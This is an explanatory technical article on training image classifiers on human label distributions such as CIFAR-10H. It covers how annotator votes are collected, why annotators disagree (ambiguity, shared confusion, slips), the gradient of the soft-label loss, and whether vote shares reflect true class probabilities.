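# Training image classifiers on human label distributions, and whether they inherit human confusions

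## What a split vote on an image can mean

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as airplane, cat or truck. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. To train one, developers collect pictures, label each with a class, and adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. They usually give each picture one label and treat it as correct, but they can instead ask many people what each picture shows and train the network on the whole spread of answers. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) did this in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, using CIFAR-10H, a collection of about 51 human answers for each of 10,000 small photographs. However, people disagree about pictures for different reasons, and only some of those reasons make their answers worth copying.

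### From votes to probabilities

A classifier outputs one number per class, each between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Researchers read them as probabilities and take the most probable class as the model's answer. Accuracy, the most common score, is the share of pictures on which that answer matches the ground-truth label, the single class the dataset records as correct. The other probabilities don't affect accuracy. As Peterson and colleagues point out, a network can put far too much or too little probability on its answer and still score perfectly. They add that a network that confuses a dog with a cat arguably generalises better than one that confuses it with a truck, although accuracy counts each as one error.

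In an invented example, a dataset with ten classes contains a blurry 32×32-pixel colour photograph labelled as a deer. Of the 51 people who look at it, 20 answer deer, 28 answer horse and 3 answer dog.

An image's recorded label can be right even when most viewers disagree with it, because it can reflect information that was lost when the picture was shrunk. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) reports that the makers of CIFAR-10, the dataset behind CIFAR-10H, found their pictures by searching the internet for the class name or a narrower term, and that people then filtered out the wrong ones. The later annotators had only the shrunken picture.

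To turn the votes into a distribution, divide each count by the number of voters:

$$p_k = \frac{n_k}{N}, \qquad p_{\text{deer}} = \tfrac{20}{51} \approx 0.39, \quad p_{\text{horse}} = \tfrac{28}{51} \approx 0.55, \quad p_{\text{dog}} = \tfrac{3}{51} \approx 0.06 .$$

The result is the human label distribution for this picture. It is one kind of soft label, a training target that spreads probability over several classes. A one-hot label gives probability 1 to one class and 0 to all others. Developers who have the votes but want a one-hot label usually pick the majority label, the class that most annotators chose (strictly, the class with the most votes, which need not be more than half). The deer picture then has three candidate targets:

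| Training target | Deer | Horse | Dog | Other seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, from the ground-truth label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-hot, from the majority label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Human label distribution | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the target becomes softer and its peak moves from deer to horse. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, argue that earlier work did not separate these two effects, so a gain credited to softness might have come from better top labels. When they collected about six new annotations per image for a sample of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the top label changed on about 3% of the images. On a set of artificially blended digits, it changed on about 33%. A new top label can correct an error in the original label, but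 in the deer's case the original label was correct and the new one is wrong.

A single number can express how divided the voters are. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, use the entropy of the vote shares, scaled by the number of classes $K$:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k .$$

Normalized entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes fall evenly on all classes. For the deer picture it is about 0.37. It would be the same if the 28 votes had gone to deer and the 20 to horse, because entropy measures how much people disagree, not whether they are right.

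Researchers summarize the answers across a dataset in a confusion matrix, a table of how often items of each true class receive each answer. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) builds one from CIFAR-10H by averaging the vote distributions of all pictures that share a ground-truth label. The deer row then shows how often people answer deer, horse, dog and so on for pictures labeled deer. These averages don't show how votes vary between pictures. A value of 0.10 for horse in the deer row could mean that every deer picture draws a tenth of its votes for horse, or that everyone mistakes one deer picture in ten for a horse. The difference matters for a network that learns from individual pictures.

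Calibration is the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often its answers are correct. If a well-calibrated model gives its answer a probability of 0.8 on each of a hundred pictures, about eighty of the answers are correct. When votes are split, calibration depends on what counts as correct. Suppose a hundred pictures are each recorded as a deer and have the same votes as the example, and a model answers horse with probability 0.95 every time. If the majority label counts as correct, all hundred answers are right and the model is slightly underconfident. If a randomly chosen annotator's answer counts, about 55 are right and the model is badly overconfident. If the recorded label counts, every answer is wrong. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the majority label and the annotators' votes is a practical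 problem, because a model adjusted to look well calibrated on majority labels can stay overconfident relative to the votes.

### Ambiguity, shared confusion and slips

If blur has erased whatever separates a deer from a horse, leaving a brown body on long legs with no visible antlers or tail, a zoologist with hours to look would do no better than the 51 annotators. This uncertainty is called ambiguity, because the image itself does not settle the class. (*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) instead calls this "impossibility" and uses "ambiguity" for unclear instructions.) *Human-in-the-loop* (Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows a CIFAR-10H picture recorded as a deer on which almost every class received votes and the annotators as a group could not recover the label.

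Ambiguous images give the best reason to train a model to match the vote split. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue that where annotators legitimately disagree, their distribution is itself the correct target, rather than an estimate of it. On a 60–40 split, they say, a model that is 60% confident in its answer is more useful than one that is 100% confident. This is a convincing argument for spreading the probability across answers, but a less convincing one for matching the exact vote shares, because the fraction of people who give an answer may differ from the fraction of such images for which it is correct. If 70 of every 100 similarly blurred images showed deer, the best output would be 0.70 for deer, even if 55% of people answered horse. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* treats such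 distortions, including those from annotators' subjectivity, as a separate and harder problem.

Now suppose that the picture does contain the answer. The ears and slender neck are still visible at 32 pixels, and anyone who knows deer well would get it right, but most people see a large brown animal in a field and choose horse. The counts are again 20, 28 and 3. This is shared confusion, in which many people make the same mistake on the same kind of image. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* cites the common belief that Los Angeles is west of Reno, when it is actually east.

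In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected new human labels for the training pictures of CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class relative, CIFAR-100. Their annotators favoured the label horse over deer. For the CIFAR-100 classes pine tree, shrew and streetcar, the most common answer was wrong. The totals alone are not enough to establish that the pictures held enough detail for a right answer, so some of the errors may be due to ambiguity.

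If the goal is to name the animal, shared confusion is a reason not to copy the votes, but the same votes are the right data for predicting what people will answer. Peterson and colleagues mention one such use, a driverless car that has to infer what nearby human drivers will do. Shared confusion also fits poorly into some common ways of sorting disagreement. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates plausible variation, where people give their best judgement and more than one answer may hold, from errors such as attention slips. Someone who looks carefully at a recognisable deer and answers horse has given their best judgement and is wrong. Agreement among annotators doesn't show that they are right, since, as Harvey and colleagues stress, they can all be applying the same flawed assumption.

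The remaining possibility is a slip, an unsystematic mistake by one annotator, such as clicking the wrong button. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) traces slips to passing states such as inattention or fatigue. Hechinger and colleagues give a likely example from CIFAR-10H, an easily recognised frog that one annotator labelled a horse and another a deer. Slips carry no information about the image, so there is no reason to train a network to reproduce them, but they also have little effect on the majority label. According to *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance*, errors in two-way choices tend to cancel under majority rule when people make different mistakes rather than the same ones and the average person is right more than half the time.

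Slips alone are unlikely to explain the 28 votes for horse on the deer picture. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, drew one annotator's label at random for each CIFAR-10H picture and found that 5.1% of these labels were wrong. Even if all of those errors were slips, 51 people would make an average of 2.6 per picture. Spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, that would give horse about 0.3 of a vote. The three dog votes are more likely to be slips, although three slips on the same wrong class would also be unusual.

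The same error rate shows that most real disagreement depends on the picture. If every answer carried a 5.1% risk of error whatever the image, all 51 annotators would agree on only $0.949^{51}$, or about 7%, of the pictures, but Singh and Pakrashi report unanimous votes on 35.7%. Errors must therefore be concentrated on certain pictures. A few careless annotators cannot explain the difference, because as long as pictures are assigned to annotators at random, the figure stays at 7% even if some annotators make many more errors than others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labelling, found a similar pattern in text, where error varied much more between documents (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between labellers (0.30) or between single trials (0.22).

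Which other classes people choose is also informative. Singh and Pakrashi found that second-choice votes in CIFAR-10H fall into pairs such as deer with horse and cat with dog. In the labels that Wei and colleagues collected, people mistake each class mostly for one or a few similar classes, and for the rest at a low and roughly even rate. Slips would produce that low, even rate. The errors concentrated on similar classes are harder to interpret, because the resemblance between deer and horses, for example, makes some pictures undecidable and also misleads people on decidable ones. Ambiguity and shared confusion can therefore produce the same vote counts.

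More votes of the same kind will not distinguish the two reasons for a split. They do make the shares more precise, which matters for a close vote. If the shares in the example were the true ones, a fresh group of 51 people would still put deer level with horse or ahead of it about one time in eight. But with five thousand voters, the horse share would settle near its long-run value whichever reason applied. Harvey and colleagues point out that problems which look alike in the labels need different remedies. Retraining annotators can reduce their errors, while a picture without enough information has to be reprocessed or dropped. Harvey and colleagues also note that some managers treat all low agreement as error and refuse to pay the annotators, which does not make an unreadable picture any clearer.

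### Inherited probability and inherited decisions

A network that reproduced the votes exactly would output 0.55 for horse on the deer picture, so its answer would be horse. This is an inherited decision, in which the model chooses the wrong class because people chose it. Another network trained on the same kind of votes might output 0.60 for deer, 0.35 for horse and 0.05 for dog. Its answer would be deer, which matches the record, but the 0.40 it assigns to the other classes is inherited probability.

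Inherited probabilities affect accuracy only when they change the classifier's decision. They still matter to anyone who uses the probabilities directly, such as a wildlife survey that sends every picture with more than 0.3 on horse to a human reviewer. Whether they do harm depends on why the votes split. If the picture is ambiguous, 0.35 on horse is a useful warning. If the deer is plainly recognisable but people tend to get it wrong, the image does not justify that doubt. The same distinction applies to inherited decisions. Some errors on undecidable pictures are unavoidable, but a network that has learned a human confusion can make avoidable errors on every new deer of the same type.

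Most of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H doesn't change which class wins the vote, so a model can learn from it only through the label probabilities. A wrong class can win only if more than half of the votes on an image are wrong. Since about 5% of all votes are wrong, this can happen on at most a tenth of the images, and the true share is probably much lower. Hechinger and colleagues report that sorting the images by majority label gives classes of 981 to 1,015 images, compared with 1,000 each under the original labels, though images that swap classes can cancel out in these totals.

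Collapsing the votes into a majority label does not remove the danger. The deer picture's one-hot target then assigns probability 1 to horse, while the human label distribution keeps 0.39 on deer. Only the ground-truth label gives the right class, and a network trained on it may still answer horse because deer and horses look alike in images. A wrong answer that matches a common human mistake is therefore weak evidence that the model inherited the mistake from the votes, until someone compares the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the votes.

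Whether to train a classifier on human label distributions depends on how much the votes improve its accuracy, its calibration and its performance on images unlike those in its training set. It also depends on which human errors the classifier learns from the votes, and whether those errors change its top prediction or only the probabilities it assigns.

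## How human label distributions are collected

The vote shares for a picture depend on the picture and on how researchers ask the question. Annotators may answer differently if they are in a hurry, can say they are unsure, or are paid for each extra answer. The collections in this table all use small images but differ in how many people answered and in what form.

| Collection | Pictures | Answers per picture | What each person gives |
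|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures | about 51 | one class |
| CIFAR-10S | 1,000 of the same pictures, mostly contested ones | about 6 | one or two classes with probabilities, plus classes ruled out |
| CIFAR-10N | 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures | 3 | one class |
| CIFAR-100N | 50,000 CIFAR-100 training pictures | 1 | a broad group, then one class |
| Re-annotated digits | about 5,500 real and blended digits | about 6 | yes, no or unsure for each digit |

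### The CIFAR-10H protocol

Peterson and colleagues collected labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw one picture at a time, surrounded by the ten class names (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), and clicked one name. The positions of the names varied between workers, so a habit of clicking in the same spot would not favour any one class. The researchers asked workers to answer "as quickly and accurately as possible" but set no time limit.

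After some practice, each worker labelled 200 pictures, 20 from each class. Every 20 trials an obvious picture appeared as an attention check, and the researchers removed the 14 of 2,571 workers who scored below 75% on them. The remaining 2,557 workers gave the 511,400 judgments in the dataset, between 47 and 63 for each picture.

Workers earned $1.50 per session, which took 15 minutes on average. They spent at most 4.5 seconds per picture on average, since the session also included practice and checks. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from haste, and more time might have resolved it. Workers also had to choose one of the ten classes, so a guess counts as much as a confident answer.

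Peterson and colleagues chose low-resolution images because people make so few errors on sharp photographs of clearly different things that fifty answers per picture would show almost no disagreement. In *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) used the same votes to study how people sort objects into categories. They report that workers saw each 32×32 picture enlarged to 160×160 pixels, and that most of the pictures are identifiable at that size. Enlarging smooths a picture but cannot restore lost detail. Battleday and colleagues note that low resolution creates doubt by removing information, whereas earlier laboratory studies created it by using very similar stimuli. CIFAR-10H is therefore likely to contain more true ambiguity than a set of sharp photographs would, and people who mix up deer and horses at this resolution may not do so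 at full resolution.

Annotators mostly agree on the pictures in CIFAR-10H. *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) compared ten image datasets with several annotations per picture and found the highest agreement in CIFAR-10H, where on average 95.4% of the votes matched the majority label. The figure was 93.3% for plankton and 65.3% for photographs of pigs' tails that annotators graded for injury. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) cites an estimate that only around 30% of CIFAR-10H pictures show high disagreement, and finds that on about 77% the votes fall on no more than two classes. The human label distribution is therefore close to a one-hot label for most CIFAR-10H pictures, and only a minority provide much extra information.

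Voters' agreement with the recorded label varies widely within a single class. Schmarje and colleagues show some pictures recorded as cats that every voter labeled cat, and one that only 4% did. Several of these pictures have a majority label of dog, frog or deer.

The released data include individual human labels as well as the totals. Each label comes with an annotator number, a response time and a trial number, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning. Researchers can use these to recompute the label shares without the fastest answers, check whether workers make more errors late in a session, or estimate how reliable each worker is.

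### Where the recorded labels came from

An annotator who calls a picture labeled deer a horse is disagreeing with a label that other people assigned. CIFAR-10's creators paid students to filter the images returned by their searches. Each student took one class, including its narrower terms (for ship, these included "cargo ship" and "frigate"), and rejected pictures that did not belong. Students could keep a picture if it looked like a photograph, it showed one prominent object of the class, and people would probably give the class name when asked what was in it. The creators told them that wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly rejecting one. The students were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush, and the creators then checked every label themselves.

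This was a careful procedure, but the students answered an easier question than the CIFAR-10H workers did. A student looking at a blurry brown animal already knew that the search term was "deer" and only had to decide whether to object, while a worker had to choose among ten options in a few seconds. Knowing the search term can also make people see what they expect. As a safeguard, the instruction sheet let students keep an object seen from an odd angle or partly hidden only if they thought they might have named it correctly without the prompt, but that is difficult to judge after seeing the prompt.

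*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* reports that some pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set, which CIFAR-10H covers, are mislabelled. If a picture of a horse has the wrong label, 51 people who correctly answer "horse" all count as mistaken.

Some disagreements may be about what the class names mean. CIFAR-10's makers chose where to draw the line between automobiles and trucks, and they excluded pickup trucks from both classes. A worker who draws the line elsewhere can see a vehicle clearly and still give an answer that counts as an error. A confusion matrix does not separate these errors from those caused by an ambiguous image or a failure to recognise the object.

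### How precise the vote shares are

Fifty-one voters are a sample from a much larger group of people who might have answered. If a share $p$ of that group would choose a class, and $N$ of them vote independently, the observed share typically misses $p$ by about one standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{51}} \approx 0.07, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{6}} = 0.20 .$$

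With 51 votes on an image, a label whose true share is 0.60 will usually have an observed share between 0.53 and 0.67. With six votes, the observed share can only be a multiple of one sixth, and 0.33 or 0.83 would not be unusual. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would require 2,400 votes on the image.

The next table shows how this affects an image that 60% of people would label as one class and 40% as another. The last column gives the chance that a class that 5% of people would choose receives no votes.

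| Voters | Standard error | The 40% class wins | A 5% class gets no votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 35% | 86% |
| 6 | 0.20 | 18%, with a tie in another 28% | 74% |
| 51 | 0.07 | 7% | 7% |

When only a few people label an image, their majority label may differ from the one most people would choose, and a class may get zero votes only because nobody in the small group happened to choose it. Much of this error averages out across a whole dataset. Each row of the CIFAR-10H confusion matrix is based on about 51,000 votes, so the matrix is far more precise than the label distribution for any single image.

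The share of pictures with unanimous labels depends partly on the number of voters, because unanimity is much easier to reach with three people than with 51. All three voters agree on 60.3% of the CIFAR-10N pictures, while all 51 agree on 35.7% of the CIFAR-10H pictures, but this difference does not mean the CIFAR-10N pictures are clearer.

### Asking each person for more than one class

A vote also does not record how sure the annotator was. Collins and colleagues describe an image for which every annotator is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another. Every vote goes to the first class, so the human label distribution shows certainty even though everyone was nearly undecided. Adding annotators would not help, because vote shares measure how many people favor each class, not how strongly they favor it.

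For CIFAR-10S, Collins and colleagues asked 248 people to report their uncertainty directly. Participants named the most probable class and gave it a probability from 0 to 100, could do the same for a second class, and ticked every class the image definitely did not show. The researchers also asked them to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond, because earlier work had found that this produces more representative answers. This instruction may also mix participants' own uncertainty with their predictions of other people's.

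These answers rarely cover all ten classes, so the researchers had to assign probabilities to the rest. Suppose someone gives truck 70% and automobile 20%. The remaining 10% can be split equally among the other eight classes, at 1.25% each. If the person has ruled out all six animals, it can be split between airplane and ship, at 5% each. CIFAR-10S uses the second method and averages the completed distributions over the people who saw the picture.

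Averaging people's stated probabilities can make a small group more informative than counting their votes. The standard error is the standard deviation of the stated probabilities divided by $\sqrt{N}$. For a given average, that standard deviation is largest when everyone states 0 or 1, as single votes effectively require. If six people's stated probabilities average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is about 0.08, close to that of 51 votes. In practice, the two methods agree only moderately on which pictures are uncertain, with a correlation of 0.60 between the entropies of the CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-10H distributions. Perfect agreement was unlikely because averaging probabilities measures average belief, while voting counts first choices. Collins and colleagues also acknowledge that each answer takes considerably more time, so using fewer people does not reduce the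 total time in proportion.

Bias is the larger worry. Pavlovic and colleagues cite cognitive science research finding that people are poorly calibrated when they have to produce numbers. In one study, people showed little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but were markedly overconfident when they had to state numerical ranges. If six people all report 95% confidence on pictures where they are right 70% of the time, their average will be precise but too high, and adding more people with the same bias will not correct it.

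When Pavlovic and colleagues re-annotated their digits, they therefore asked annotators for words rather than numbers. For each image, annotators answered yes, no or unsure to every digit from 0 to 9. The researchers chose this over a tick-all-that-apply list because survey research finds that people tend to tick the first plausible option and think less about the rest. They recruited 480 people, gave each about 70 images, and excluded anyone who failed any of three attention checks.

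Pavlovic and colleagues convert these answers into a probability distribution in two ways, counting each "unsure" as either half a yes or a full yes. If an annotator answers yes to 4 and unsure to 9, the first method gives 0.67 for 4 and 0.33 for 9, while the second gives 0.50 for each. If an annotator answers no to all ten digits, the full probability goes to an eleventh class, "not a digit". CIFAR-10H workers had no equivalent option. Both methods treat every "unsure" alike, although the researchers acknowledge that some people use the word more readily than others.

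Annotators seem to be unsure more often about harder images. On an average MNIST image, 14% of annotators were unsure about at least one digit, compared with 42% on an average blended digit. People also took longer over images that drew more uncertainty, with rank correlations of 0.39 for MNIST and 0.48 for the blended digits. This suggests that the response times in CIFAR-10H may carry some of the information that its single votes leave out. The levels of disagreement are a poor guide to handwriting in general, because Pavlovic and colleagues picked their images to include many that were hard or ambiguous for a simple network. Collins and colleagues likewise took 886 of their 1,000 pictures from those with the highest entropy in CIFAR-10H.

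### Few answers on many pictures

Wei and colleagues instead wanted full training sets with realistic labelling errors, so that researchers could test methods for learning from imperfect labels. They therefore spread their budget over 50,000 pictures per dataset. For CIFAR-10N, three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each picture, and the team arranged the answers into five sets of one-hot labels. Their noise rate is the share of labels that differ from the ground-truth label.

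| CIFAR-10N label set | How Wei and colleagues chose the label | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | majority of the three, or a random one if all differ | 9.03% |
| Random 1, 2 and 3 | the first, second or third answer | 17.23%, 18.12% and 17.64% |
| Worst | a wrong answer wherever at least one exists | 40.21% |

Only the three random sets show how often individual people's labels differ from the ground truth. Wei and colleagues built the worst set by comparing each picture's three labels with the ground truth and keeping a wrong one if there was any, so its 40% is the share of pictures that at least one of three people labeled wrongly.

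The rate of about 18% is more than three times the 5.1% that Li and colleagues found in CIFAR-10H. Harder pictures cannot explain this, because CIFAR-10 was split into training and test sets at random. The working conditions, however, differed. Wei and colleagues paid three cents for ten pictures, less than half the CIFAR-10H rate per picture, and gave large bonuses to workers who submitted more than the average. They blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed or regular pattern, and did not use the correct labels to approve or reject work. No experiment has separated the effects of these conditions, but the comparison shows that human error rates depend on the labelling procedure as well as on the pictures. A network trained on such votes learns errors caused by workers' haste as well as those caused by how the images look.

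Carelessness does not explain all the errors, however. The noise rate of the worst set implies that all three workers were right on 59.79% of the pictures, yet all three agreed on 60.27%. On the remaining 0.48%, about 240 pictures, they all gave the same wrong answer. If every picture were equally likely to be mislabelled and the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, this would happen on only three or four pictures. Some of the 240 probably have the wrong original label in the dataset. The others must lead people to the same wrong class, either because the image is too unclear to decide or because it is misleading.

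Only one worker labeled each image in CIFAR-100N, so the dataset has no vote shares for individual images. The worker first chose one of 20 broad groups, then a class within it, and could go back to change the group. Every class was shown with an example image. Compared with the official labels, 25.60% of the group choices and 40.20% of the final classes were wrong. Choosing the wrong group ruled out the right class unless the worker went back, so more than half of the errors in the final classes began with the choice of group.

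### The confusions people make

The same pairs of classes are confused across these collections. In CIFAR-10H, Battleday and colleagues found that the most confused pairs included automobiles and trucks, deer and horses, and cats and dogs. In CIFAR-10N, workers confused automobiles and trucks in roughly 25% to 30% of cases, far more than other classes, and mostly mistook animals for other animals. Two separate groups of workers made these mistakes under quite different conditions, so which pairs people confuse probably depends on the images and the class names, although the overall error rate depends heavily on the procedure.

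Some confusions are asymmetric. Workers mistook deer for horses more often than horses for deer, and trucks for automobiles more often than automobiles for trucks. CIFAR-10 contains equal numbers of every class, so symmetric confusions would leave the labels equally common. In the majority labels that Wei and colleagues compiled, however, automobile and ship appear too often and deer and cat too rarely. The asymmetry between deer and horse could arise because features of a deer suggest a horse to many people, or because people who can't tell which animal they see choose the more familiar one. The asymmetry alone therefore doesn't show whether the pictures are misleading or undecidable.

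People's errors also vary between images of the same class. Wei and colleagues used a network trained on correct labels to sort the images in each class into five groups of similar-looking images, then counted the wrong answers in each group. The pattern of errors differed between groups of the same class far more than expected by chance ($p = 1.8 \times 10^{-36}$).

The mistakes were more extreme with a hundred classes. Workers confused snakes and worms in about 20% of cases, and also mixed up cockroaches with beetles and foxes with wolves. They also confused larger groups of classes, such as shark, whale, dolphin and trout, or boy, girl, baby and man. Streetcar was one of the classes whose most common answer was wrong. Workers used that label only about 200 times, although the dataset contains 500 pictures of streetcars.

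Workers used the label "man" at least 750 times, although the dataset has only 500 pictures in that class. Some of the excess comes from pictures with two objects rather than from confusion. Wei and colleagues show photographs of a man holding up a flatfish, which the dataset labels "flatfish" and workers tended to label "man". The dataset's makers had told their students to reject pictures with two equally prominent objects, but they missed these. Both labels are correct, but one counts as an error because the dataset allows only one label per picture.

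## What training on a distribution does to the network

To train a network on human label distributions, developers keep the same architecture and training procedure but replace the one-hot label in the loss function with the vote shares. The loss function measures how badly an output fits its target, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

### The loss and its gradient

For each picture, the last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and these scores can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

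$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

If $p$ is the target, the usual loss is the cross-entropy between target and prediction:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k .$$

With a one-hot label, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the labelled class. With a human label distribution, the loss is the sum of this term over every class that received votes, weighted by each class's share of the votes.

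To lower the loss, training works out how it changes with each score and moves the scores the other way. Since $\log q_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ and the target's entries add up to 1, the loss equals

$$H(p,q) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_k p_k z_k .$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_k$ is $q_k$ and that of the second is $p_k$, so

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = q_k - p_k .$$

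When the network gives a class more probability than its target, the gradient for that class's score is positive, so the next training step lowers the score, and it raises the score if the probability is below the target. The step is proportional to the gap between the probability and the target. Training uses the chain rule to work out from the score gradients how to change the weights, the network's internal numbers.

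Take the invented deer picture again, with 20 votes for deer, 28 for horse and 3 for dog. Suppose that partway through training the network gives deer 0.50, horse 0.30, dog 0.10 and the other seven classes 0.10 between them. The gradients are:

| Training target | Deer | Horse | Dog | Other seven classes, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, from the ground-truth label | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
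| One-hot, from the majority label | 0.50 | −0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Human label distribution | 0.11 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

With the ground-truth label, the next training step raises the deer score and lowers the horse score. With the human distribution, it lowers the deer score and raises the horse score, because the network already gives deer a higher probability than the voters' 0.39. The majority label moves the scores in the same directions as the human distribution, but much further.

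### Where training comes to rest

The cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = \underbrace{-\sum_k p_k \log p_k}_{\text{entropy of the votes}} + \underbrace{\sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}}_{\text{KL divergence}} .$$

The first part depends only on the votes, so training cannot change it. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the human distribution. It is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$, so the best prediction is the vote distribution. In the example, the loss is 1.07 (with natural logarithms), of which 0.86 is the entropy of the votes and 0.21 can be removed by training. A loss on soft labels therefore looks high even when the fit is perfect, and is not comparable with a loss on one-hot labels.

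The order of $p$ and $q$ in the divergence matters when a network cannot match the votes exactly. With $p$ first, the divergence is very large if the network gives almost no probability to a class that people chose. Singh and colleagues argue that for votes split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reversed divergence would be lowest at (1, 0, 0). This is wrong for a network that can output any distribution, because the reversed divergence, like the original, is zero at the vote shares, while at (1, 0, 0) it is about 0.51.

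A real network has to use one set of weights for all pictures, so it may not reach $p$ on each of them. Suppose it cannot tell two pictures apart and must give both the same output. Their combined loss is

$$H(p_1,q) + H(p_2,q) = 2\,H\!\left(\tfrac{p_1+p_2}{2},\, q\right),$$

which is lowest when $q$ is the average of the two vote distributions. If 55% of people called one picture a horse and 15% called the other a horse, the best output for both is 0.35. Unlimited capacity removes this compromise on the training pictures. For the network to output the right distribution on new pictures as well, it also needs enough data.

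A network can also learn probabilities from one-hot labels, through the same averaging. If a hundred pictures look alike to the network, and 70 are labeled deer and 30 horse, its best output is 0.70 for deer. More generally, Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) prove in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* that if the network has enough capacity, one-hot labels drawn from the true class probabilities lead to the same best predictor as the probabilities themselves. With unlimited data, then, soft targets would make no difference to the final network.

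With limited data, a large network can fit each picture's single label without learning how often similar pictures have other labels. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) explains that no finite scores give a class a probability of exactly 1, so training on a one-hot target keeps widening the gap between the labelled class's score and the rest. If the nine wrong classes have equal scores, the gap is 6.8 when the labelled class has a probability of 0.99 and 11.4 at 0.9999. Under the human distribution for the deer picture, the horse score settles 0.34 above the deer score. But the seven classes without votes still have a target of zero, so their scores keep falling. About a third of CIFAR-10H pictures have unanimous votes, so their human labels are also one-hot.

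Training also becomes steadier. Networks usually update their weights after each small random batch of pictures. Morad and colleagues show that when the targets are the true probabilities, the best network has a zero gradient on every picture. With one-hot labels, even the best network has a nonzero gradient on each ambiguous picture, and these gradients cancel only on average. In an experiment on synthetic data, networks trained on true probabilities, noisy probabilities and one-hot labels approached the minimum equally fast. Only the network trained on true probabilities reached it, while the others stayed nearby, at a distance that grew with the noise. The proofs assume a better-behaved loss surface than real networks have, but Morad and colleagues found similar gains in stability on real images.

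Soft labels should therefore matter most when images are scarce. Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2023) likewise recommend, as a rule of thumb, softer labels for small datasets and harder labels for large ones in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*.

### The premise that votes track the world

The mathematics so far shows that a network trained on votes will tend to reproduce them, but not that this makes it a better classifier. To argue that it does, Peterson and colleagues start from the loss on pictures the network has not seen. For each such picture $x$, every class $c$ should count in proportion to its true probability, $P(c \mid x)$. A one-hot label is the right substitute for these probabilities only if every class but the labeled one has a probability of zero, and the votes suggest that this is often false. The researchers conclude that if the human distribution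 reflects the true probabilities better than a one-hot label does, it should take their place in the loss, which gives the cross-entropy above.

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) treats the vote share as a noisy estimate of the class probability, with errors that average out to zero. It points out that an ordinary one-hot label is the same kind of estimate. On this view, collecting 51 votes repeats the measurement 51 times. But this works only if people's answers follow the true probabilities, and the voting procedure doesn't guarantee that.

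*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* merges the ten CIFAR-10H classes into animals and vehicles, then uses the human votes to estimate the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach. If a picture has probability $\eta$ of showing an animal, even a perfect classifier errs on it with probability $\min(\eta, 1-\eta)$, and the lowest error rate is the average of this quantity over all pictures. The estimate from the votes is higher than the 0.05% error of an actual classifier, a Vision Transformer, so the votes must overstate the uncertainty. The limited number of voters cannot be the reason, since the paper proves that having few votes makes the estimate too low on average.

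The paper attributes the excess to the annotators seeing only shrunken pictures. But the Vision Transformer also worked from the shrunken pictures, so they must almost always have kept the detail that separates animals from vehicles. Annotators' slips or haste probably caused at least some of the excess. The test cannot settle how well the votes reflect reality for deer and horses, because both are animals.

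The paper's remedy is to rescale the votes against the recorded labels. This assumes only that a picture with more votes for a class is more likely to belong to it. Shared confusion can make even this assumption false. For example, a picture of a recognisable deer with 28 votes for horse would rank as more likely to be a horse than an undecidable picture with 20.

Peterson and colleagues' argument only requires the votes to be closer to the truth than the one-hot label is. Suppose the deer picture is ambiguous, and 60% of pictures like it show deer and 40% show horses. The votes are then off by 0.21 on deer and 0.15 on horse, while the one-hot label of deer is off by 0.40 on both, so the votes are the better target even though the majority is wrong. But if the picture is recognisably a deer, the one-hot label is exactly right and the votes are off by 0.61 on deer.

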